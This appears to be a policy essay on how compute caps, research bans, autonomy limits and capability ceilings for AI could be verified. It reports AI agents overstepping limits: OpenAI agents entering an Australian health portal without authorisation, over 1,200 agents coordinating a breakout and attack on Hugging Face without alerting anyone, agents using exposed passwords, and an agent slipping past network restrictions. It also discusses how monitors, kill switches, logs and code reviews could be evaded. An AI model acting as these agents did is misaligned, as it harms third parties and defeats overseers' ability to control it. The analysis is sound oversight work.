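Supporters of compute caps want a research ban because better algorithms would let developers reach the capabilities a cap is meant to prevent with less compute. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in about three days instead of two years. These times use the draft's assumptions, which include faster and less precise arithmetic than the earlier examples.

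Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, about two years' progress at once. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump, or of a kind of AI that needed few chips to begin with. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes lowering the thresholds as algorithms improve, but that would eventually mean monitoring ordinary computers.

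### How many chips and people the research takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training stage of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the size of the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. For about half of the innovations, those experiments would have been possible on eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Nine of the 36 used almost no computation, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, though testing them can take many chips for a short time. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day.

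These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and closed labs' unpublished work. The compute used per innovation was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028, though a site of that size would still be hard to tell apart from a supermarket in overhead images. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

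Other research suggests that the most important discoveries are harder to make in secret. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved. When the results were extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, in line with the trend for notable models in 2023, two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Researchers with few chips might therefore overlook a major advance, and a limit on compute would make such advances harder to find as well as to use.

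That conclusion rests on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the transformer doesn't illustrate it well. A modern transformer was already about eight times as efficient at a level of performance it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or a few seconds on an H100, so a hidden team would have noticed the advantage. The balance between model size and training data is a better example, because it makes little difference in small models.

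Researchers would also adapt to a cap by looking for methods that work at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points to DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. A Llama model that was no stronger took 31 million on better chips. Scarcity may have encouraged that efficiency, but 2.8 million chip-hours is still 2,000 chips running for two months. A hidden team could find promising ideas with eight chips, but would need many more to learn which ones work in a frontier model.

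Estimates of how many people can do this research vary even more. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, partly by counting the names on published papers, and think a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, gave the lowest figure, under 150. He was counting people he would trust with a huge compute budget, and many more could have a good idea and test it on eight chips.

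### Scher's 28 ways to check

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking a ban and sorts them by target:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small, loyal teams |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, advance review of research plans | Work done somewhere else |
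| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of what users ask AI models to do | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and know-how | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or stolen, guarding unpublished methods | Whatever has already spread |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding covert projects. Whistleblowers need a secure way to report, a reward, and asylum for themselves and their families. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could not fund rewards that way if the offender were a government that refused to pay a fine, and Scher and colleagues concede that rewards could look like paying people to betray their country.

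Whistleblowing works much better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a project has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 members, the chance of at least one report within a year is above 99 per cent. With 20 it is 18 per cent, and with five it is 5 per cent. Even the 99 per cent figure may be too high for a police state, given how long the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret with tens of thousands of employees.

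Intelligence agencies can watch for unusual hiring, chip rentals and researchers who disappear from public view. They have less evidence to look for than with nuclear weapons, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much physical presence, and the research needs few of them. Even a good tip might not expose a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. If the council did agree, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but someone inside could still wipe a disk.

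Scher favours automated code review at declared organisations. An AI system would read all of a lab's code and report only apparent breaches, so that human inspectors never saw trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the lab had submitted everything, and confidence that nobody had tricked the system and that it was not sabotaging the review. The system would also have to recognise a training method that nobody had seen before, and a model that can do that reliably may be able to do the forbidden research itself.

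The most promising check relies on the need for scale. Inspectors would review the code for every large declared training run and allow only methods that were already known or were irrelevant to frontier AI. A team might secretly discover a new method on eight chips, but it could not use that method in any monitored data centre. The check would miss training in undeclared data centres. It would also need a reliable list of known methods, and companies keep many of theirs secret. Unless companies disclosed these methods to inspectors when the ban began, they could pass off new discoveries as old trade secrets.

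A ban could slow research even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses informally that making frontier research a crime would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, since investors would withdraw and most researchers obey the law. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to about 12 per cent. The remaining researchers would probably do better than that by concentrating on the best ideas, and the ban would not deter a government that ordered its own scientists to continue.

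### When AI does the research

Automating AI research weakens the best source of evidence about a covert project, which is the people working on it. Such a project needs both experts and chips while people do the research, but Scher points out that it needs only chips once AI systems can do it. At the rate worked out earlier, 1,000 H100s could run about 4,000 research agents. A handful of trusted officials could oversee them, so there would be few people to defect, be interviewed or stop appearing at conferences.

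Governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people. A classifier could check every prompt a model receives and everything it writes, and flag forbidden research. This works only on declared chips, and only if users cannot disguise their requests. Scher also suggests preventing the creation of models that can do this research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data. That would have been more useful a few years ago, because frontier developers already have models that do much of their research work. A ban adopted now would depend on keeping covert projects from obtaining those models, and Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

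### Precedents from physics, cryptography and biology

American law already classifies some information from the moment it is created, regardless of who produced it or how. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that certain nuclear weapons information is "born secret" in this way under the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government argued that the information would be secret even if the author, Howard Morland, had worked it out himself. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine. According to Secrecy News, the government has also used the Act at least twice to classify privately developed methods of enriching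 uranium.

Secrecy about nuclear weapons research did not keep the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. It has worked better as a supplement to controls on uranium and plutonium, since a bomb design is of little use without those materials. Censors also know roughly what a bomb design looks like. AI training methods are harder to censor because they resemble ordinary software research, and anyone with a few chips can try them.

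Encryption is a closer match to AI. From the 1950s the United States classed it as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The Invention Secrecy Act also let the government forbid inventors from disclosing or using their inventions, and it issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. But academics published the main ideas of modern encryption in the 1970s, and in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that spread over the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his code, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, the year the government dropped most of its remaining controls. By then banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and AI has at least as many commercial users.

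A recent dispute over cryptography shows how far AI companies will comply with a government request to restrict research. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such work except in small teams that coordinate closely with it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* reports that they appeared to be continuing the research. The agency knew what to ask for because the companies had disclosed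 their findings, which a covert project would not do.

Biologists have paused their own research more than once. In 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous ones. Soviet weapons scientists secretly took up the same techniques. In 2012 researchers who were making the H5N1 flu virus more transmissible stopped for about a year. The US government suspended funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017. Cutting off grants is easy to enforce on scientists who depend on them. Scher and colleagues would likewise start by restricting funding and publication, but private investors pay for most frontier AI research, so a government would have to ban private spending as well as stop its own.

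### Free speech, academic freedom and surveillance

The MIRI draft's bans on publishing and teaching are the parts most open to a court challenge in the United States. A paper describing an algorithm is speech, and American courts are especially hostile to government orders that stop publication in advance. A ban on running certain experiments, or on paying for them, would be easier to defend because it restricts conduct. But a theorist could still publish an idea for somebody in another country to test.

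Universities would have a further problem. Cheaper training helps a hospital or a small laboratory as much as it helps someone evading a cap, and students could not easily know which thesis topics were safe if officials could change what was banned. Scher and colleagues reply that applied research would remain free and that the harm outside AI should be negligible, but they accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", which is a large concession where computer science departments are concerned.

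Checking a ban also involves monitoring researchers. The MIRI draft calls for monitoring the employment of those who had worked on forbidden topics or now work on neighbouring ones, and an earlier version, *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have included their whereabouts too. Scher's catalogue includes polygraphs and software that records what researchers do on their work computers. Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and prefers automated checks, with human review only when they find something.

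Scher and colleagues argue that liberty would suffer more without a ban. If algorithms kept improving, governments that wanted to maintain a cap would eventually have to monitor home computers, and if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. The point about home computers is stronger because it depends only on current trends continuing. A ban would mean watching some tens of thousands of specialists, which is less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer. But this holds only if the ban works. If small groups kept improving the algorithms in secret, governments could end up watching both the specialists and the home computers.

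## Limits on autonomy

Unlike a research ban, a limit on what AI systems may do without a person's involvement leaves developers free to make models more capable. A regulator can check such a limit fairly well if the limit restricts the system's access to things like passwords, money and networks. A rule that only requires "human control" is much harder to check, and the understandings between the United States and China on military AI are of that kind.

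### What counts as a breach

An approval rule forbids a system from taking certain actions, such as making a payment, deleting a database or changing its own code, until an authorised person approves. An article in National Law Review proposes that AI developers require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Each highly autonomous system would also have a named senior person who answers for its conduct and can pause it, much as brokers must name supervisors for their trading algorithms.

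A replication rule forbids an AI system to copy itself or acquire resources on its own. Agents start other agents as a normal part of their work, so the rule has to depend on who controls the machines. A workable rule would treat a system as in breach if it runs a copy of the model, or obtains computing power, money or passwords, beyond what an authorised person has assigned to it. An agent could then start ten helpers in its owner's cloud account, but it would break the rule if it logged into someone else's account with a stolen password, even if it copied nothing.

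Published versions of this limit are vaguer. A writer in the Mail & Guardian wants limits on autonomous replication for models near dangerous thresholds, but doesn't define what counts as a copy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as an ability that could pose severe risks, but the company was still developing tests for it.

A rule on autonomous weapons forbids them to select and attack targets on their own. A UN group of government experts has spent years trying to define such weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The US military's definition, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, leaves out identification. A 2026 Senate bill on GovInfo uses the phrase "identify,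 select, or engage", with "or" where the UN draft has "and".

If the definition uses "and", so that a weapon must do all three things by itself to count as autonomous, a government could escape it by giving a person a token part in one of them. Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, discusses this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) and would define an autonomous weapon by selection and engagement, treating identification as part of selection. The Senate bill's "or" also closes this loophole, but read by itself it could cover an ordinary homing missile, which engages its target without further help.

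### The same machine with a different setting

The same model on the same hardware can run with or without a person's approval, and the difference may be one line in a settings file. An inspector might find the approval step switched on, and the owner could switch it off an hour later. Some drones in the Ukraine war already let AI take over on the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). On Sari's reading, the UN definition of autonomous weapons excludes such a drone if a person has already chosen the target, but a software update might let the same drone select its own targets.

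Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, shows its operator a picture, and attacks after two seconds unless the operator objects. If it takes ten seconds to tell whether the picture shows an army truck or a delivery van, the operator can't check the target in time. The drone still complies with a rule that a person must be "involved", but it breaks a rule that a person must approve each target, because silence isn't approval. Whether it complies with the UN wording is unclear, since the operator could have intervened but didn't.

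Thirty seconds would be enough time for real supervision, but that too is only a software setting. An inspector would learn more by checking what the drone does when it gets no answer. If it calls off the attack, it can strike only when a person has approved. But enemy jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so an army has a strong reason to let the drone carry on, and it could make that change in wartime with no inspector present. Even with a good link, handing control back to a person before each attack slows operations, which Sari calls "operationally self-defeating".

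Office software has a slower version of the same problem. Suppose a supervisor approves all of the hundred requests an agent sends in a day. If one request in a thousand is bad, a careful supervisor would still approve all hundred on about 90 per cent of days, so a day without refusals doesn't show carelessness. The time taken is more informative. If the supervisor got through all hundred in four minutes, each took 2.4 seconds, hardly longer than the drone operator had.

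Auditors can also plant requests that anyone paying attention would refuse. If they plant ten and the supervisor approves them all, the supervisor is almost certainly not reading them. Someone who caught even half would approve all ten only about once in a thousand times. A company could make the approvals more meaningful by requiring them only for actions it cannot undo. If that reduced the hundred requests to five, the supervisor could spend several minutes on each.

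People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias. The UN draft would have states reduce this bias "as much as possible", a standard no inspector could measure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions are left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

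### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

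The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

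Even a binding treaty might permit many autonomous weapons. The December draft prohibits those that cannot comply with the laws of war, including any with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. The rest would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that delegations have repeatedly criticised as vague. The Red Cross would also prohibit only some autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the others.

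The parts of the draft that are easiest to check limit what kinds of target a weapon may attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. Some of these limits could be built into the hardware. A drone whose battery lasts 30 minutes cannot spend three hours looking for targets, whatever its software permits, but a limit on area is a software setting. The draft provides for no international inspections, and each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents.

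Lawyers disagree about when a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. The Red Cross argues that whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every attack it might make will be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on time, area and targets. Sari replies that the law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack, and at activation nobody knows which object that will be. With Israel's Harpy weapon, for example, people decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on whichever radar matches.

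Sari would let a weapon do part of the checking if its operator can predict how it will do so and account for it afterwards. That may be the better reading of the law, but the Red Cross's approach would be easier to enforce. Outsiders may be able to observe how long a weapon flew and where it struck, but they would have to test the weapon itself to judge whether its checking was predictable.

Sealed records could provide some evidence after an attack. A scheme might work like this:

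1. When an operator approves an attack, the control station saves the picture, the command, the time and the software version.
2. It sends a hash of the file, the same kind of short code used to check training runs, to an international body. The hash doesn't reveal what is in the file.
3. If another government alleges that a machine chose the target, the accused state hands over the file.
4. The body checks that the file matches the hash it already holds, which shows that nobody has altered the file since.

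A state that accused another of a drone strike without human approval would first have to establish whose drone it was. The accused state could claim to have lost the record of the approval, so a treaty requiring approval would have to treat a missing record as a breach. A state could also have a program press the approval button, and the sealed record would look genuine. In any case, few armies would hand over targeting pictures during a war.

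### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). China's official summary echoed this wording. Both governments therefore put the commitment in writing, but in separate accounts of a meeting rather than in a treaty, and with no way to verify it.

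The commitment probably requires little sacrifice, since few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to launch. A breach could stay hidden until a launch. A country could also technically comply while giving an officer only a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for making human approval a physical requirement. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from working until someone enters a code. Harack and colleagues write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to help it centralise control of its arsenal. When the United States considered sharing similar technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government feared that the Americans could use it to disable Pakistan's weapons, and nobody found a way to resolve that concern. China has raised a similar fear about tracking features in Nvidia's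 chips.

The understanding reported from Shenzhen, where President Trump met Xi on 19 November 2026, is looser. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control", a statement that doesn't mention armed forces.

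Bessent also told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. That is much stricter than a rule about major operations, because it would also cover a drone attack on a single truck. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Under the major-operations rule as Bessent described it, a general who ordered an offensive and left every later decision to software might comply. Without a written text, neither side could prove a breach, although they could raise complaints through the channel for AI incidents reported in the Associated Press' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

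### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

Companies can test limits on civilian agents much more thoroughly, and the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show why they need to. On 18 June, one of its agents was looking for figures on public spending on medicines when it got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation and opened public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI's records were good enough to establish what had happened, but the company took 54 days to discover it.

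More than 1,200 agents took part in the July breakout, which included an attack on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, and none alerted a researcher. The developer learned of the attack only after one of the targets had begun tracking it. In other cases, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords to enter online services, which would break the replication rule's ban on acquiring resources.

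OpenAI responded to the breakout by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could safely restart. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. No law required OpenAI to slow down. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the company's promise to halt development at a "Critical" level of risk is voluntary, though EU law requires frontier developers to have a safety policy of this kind.

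Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards increase the computing needed for parts of training by 20 per cent on average. A competitor that skipped the safeguards would gain an advantage, so companies have a reason to cheat on a rule requiring them.

On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was meant to stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until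 1 October. By late that month it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Isolation, passwords and logs

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes network barriers that cut off the entire training cluster and further barriers around each job. Teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to get past these barriers.

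A regulator could check this rule by tracing the cables and trying to contact an outside server from inside the cluster. Inspectors could do this without knowing what the model was learning, so even a rival state might accept the check for a declared training site. But the rule has to cover every route out. In September the agent got out through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the restrictions had not fully closed.

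Isolation is less useful once a model is deployed, because most agents need the internet for their work. Companies can instead limit what each agent can access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that remain in place even when no task needs them, and expanded its security logs. A regulator could require passwords that expire after one task, and auditors could test them by logging in as the agent.

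Logs are useful evidence only if the agent cannot edit them, so a company should store them on a machine that the agent cannot write to. An auditor can then compare the logs with records that the company doesn't control, such as bank statements. A person or a program also has to read the logs promptly. Testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Isolation and passwords can also enforce much of a replication rule. A developer can deny its agents access to the model's weights and limit outgoing traffic. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up two terabytes, which would need more than four hours to leave a data centre at one gigabit per second, and weeks over the narrow links discussed earlier. Running the copy elsewhere would take 25 H100s just to hold the weights in memory, or about seven with heavy compression. Cloud companies could refuse to rent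 out that many chips until an identified person took responsibility for them. None of these measures would stop an agent from downloading a small open-weight model and running it on a home computer.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number and sends it with each request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if someone has cancelled the job. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change the code of their experiments but all use the same few programs to run models.

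The software briefly stores recent permissions, so a cancelled job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds. At the 50 tokens a second per agent assumed earlier, 1,200 agents could write about two million tokens before the halt took effect.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In September, most of the delay came after the alert, while staff were unsure what to do. An order sent as soon as the reviewer opened the case would have stopped the run within about 19 minutes of the agent getting out. If staff had still hesitated as long as they did in September, Control Room would have saved almost no time.

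OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system. A regulator could run one by choosing a job at random, triggering an alert without warning and timing how long the model kept producing output. The timing should start at the alert, so that the test covers the people as well as the software.

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight is only partly testable in this way. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not to military ones. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. An inspector can press the stop button and check whether the overseer had authority to use it. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is about as hard to check as the UN draft's version.

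A stricter part of Article 14 covers systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A company could build this into the software by withholding the result until two people have signed in.

### From control to access

Several autonomy rules can be rewritten in the same way, as limits on what a system can open, spend or send:

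| Rule | Version based on access | What an inspector could test | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve large payments | Payments need a key that only a person holds | Try to pay with the agent's own password | Whether the person read the request |
| An AI may not copy itself or acquire resources | Agents cannot read the weights or open accounts, and outgoing traffic has a limit | Try to do both, and measure the traffic | Models with open weights |
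| A weapon may not choose its own targets | The weapon stays locked until it receives a code for one particular target | Examine the lock, if the army allows it | Changes made after the inspection |

Requiring an AI agent to have a key for actions such as payments works best for large models whose weights the developer keeps private, because the developer controls the passwords, the network and the file containing the weights. This rule also puts the burden on the company, which is in breach if an agent makes a payment without the key, regardless of what its staff thought they were supervising.

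Engineers could build locks for drones, as they did for nuclear warheads. But inspectors would have to examine thousands of drones, and an army whose drones were being jammed would want to remove the locks. A narrower treaty that limits how long and how far a weapon may operate by itself is a more realistic goal for the two years of UN talks. The Shenzhen understanding cannot become an enforceable restriction until the two governments write down which decisions it covers.

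## Ceilings on capability and on the speed of progress

Capability ceilings and speed limits restrict how capable models may become, whereas autonomy limits restrict only what models may do. A capability ceiling forbids anyone to build a model above a stated level of ability, and a ban on superintelligence is the extreme case. A speed limit lets ability rise, but no faster than a stated rate. A government could enforce either rule on its own companies only if auditors could test unreleased models. Even then, a low score would be only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score would be strong evidence that it has one.

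### Why limit results

A compute cap loses its effect as algorithms improve, but a ceiling on capability does not. If a developer learns to train a prohibited model with a tenth of the chips, the model still exceeds the ceiling. Auditors enforcing a ceiling also don't have to work out whether a person or an AI thought of an experiment. A huge model that only predicts the weather would stay legal, though a compute cap might forbid it.

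Some developers now favour limits of this kind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but give no number. On the same day, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Less than two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it. A regulator needs a way to measure capability before it can enforce any of these limits.

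### Single tests and combined scales

The simplest measure is a test of one dangerous ability. As illustrations, Fist and colleagues suggest thresholds such as an AI system finding an efficient attack on a major encryption system like RSA or AES, or someone using an AI system to design and make a biological weapon for less than a stated sum. The encryption test is easy to judge because the tester can give the system an encrypted message and check whether it can decrypt it. Testers can't run the biological test in full without making a weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory work.

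A speed limit needs a scale that keeps working as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, and can add harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, 150.

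In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that a regulator could use this index, with some private tests added to make it harder for companies to game.

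OpenAI's chief scientist prefers a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. The measure is the log-perplexity,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

where T is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. At 0.99 the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and at 0.70 about 50 per cent.

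Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the abilities OpenAI saw in its models as this number fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could converse fluently, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models became very strong at mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

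Log-perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly during training, but it leaves out everything a developer does to the model after the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, so a limit based on this number would have reflected almost no progress in that time. The number also depends on how each company splits text into tokens and on which text it uses. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A government laboratory could fix much of this problem by running every company's model on the same secret text and measuring the error per character. The score would still leave out later training, so it would have to supplement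 tests of what finished models can do.

### Working out a speed limit

Suppose a law says that a company's best model may improve by no more than 14 points a year on the Epoch index, which would hold progress to its recent trend. On 1 January a company's best model has 170 points. It finishes training a model with 177 points at the end of March and plans to release it at the end of June. Whether it has broken the law depends on which date counts:

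| Date that counts | Months since 1 January | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 3 | 28 points |
| Planned release | 6 | 14 points |
| Release after a three-month delay | 9 | 9 points |

If a speed limit counts models by their release dates, a company can comply by delaying a release while its researchers use the new model to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise argues that laws that delay releases don't slow the growth of capabilities. Public models do lag behind internal ones. According to thezvi, OpenAI's perplexity figures include an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. A speed limit therefore has to count models from the end of training, or earlier, and auditors have to test them inside the company.

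The choice of tests matters as much as the date. In August, Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no speed-up, but Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, as Fist and colleagues noted. METR's analyses put Anthropic's progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Under a law that capped progress at that earlier pace, the company would have been 10 to 190 per cent over the limit, depending on the analysis.

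Measurement error also makes the rate of progress harder to estimate over short periods. Suppose each score could be off by two points in either direction, and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores could then be off by about 2.8 points. A measured gain of seven points in six months would mean an annual rate of anywhere from 8 to 20 points, while a gain of 14 points over a full year would mean a rate between 11 and 17. Waiting a year gives a better estimate, but it delays detection of the sudden jumps the law is supposed to catch.

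A limit on each company's rate of progress would also penalize companies that are catching up. A developer that went from 140 points to 160 in a year would break it, even though it was still well behind the leading models at 174. A single ceiling for everyone, raised on a schedule, would be better. If it started at 174 and rose by seven points a year, no company could have a model above 181 after one year or 188 after two. Companies behind the frontier could catch up, and auditors would only need to compare each model with the current ceiling.

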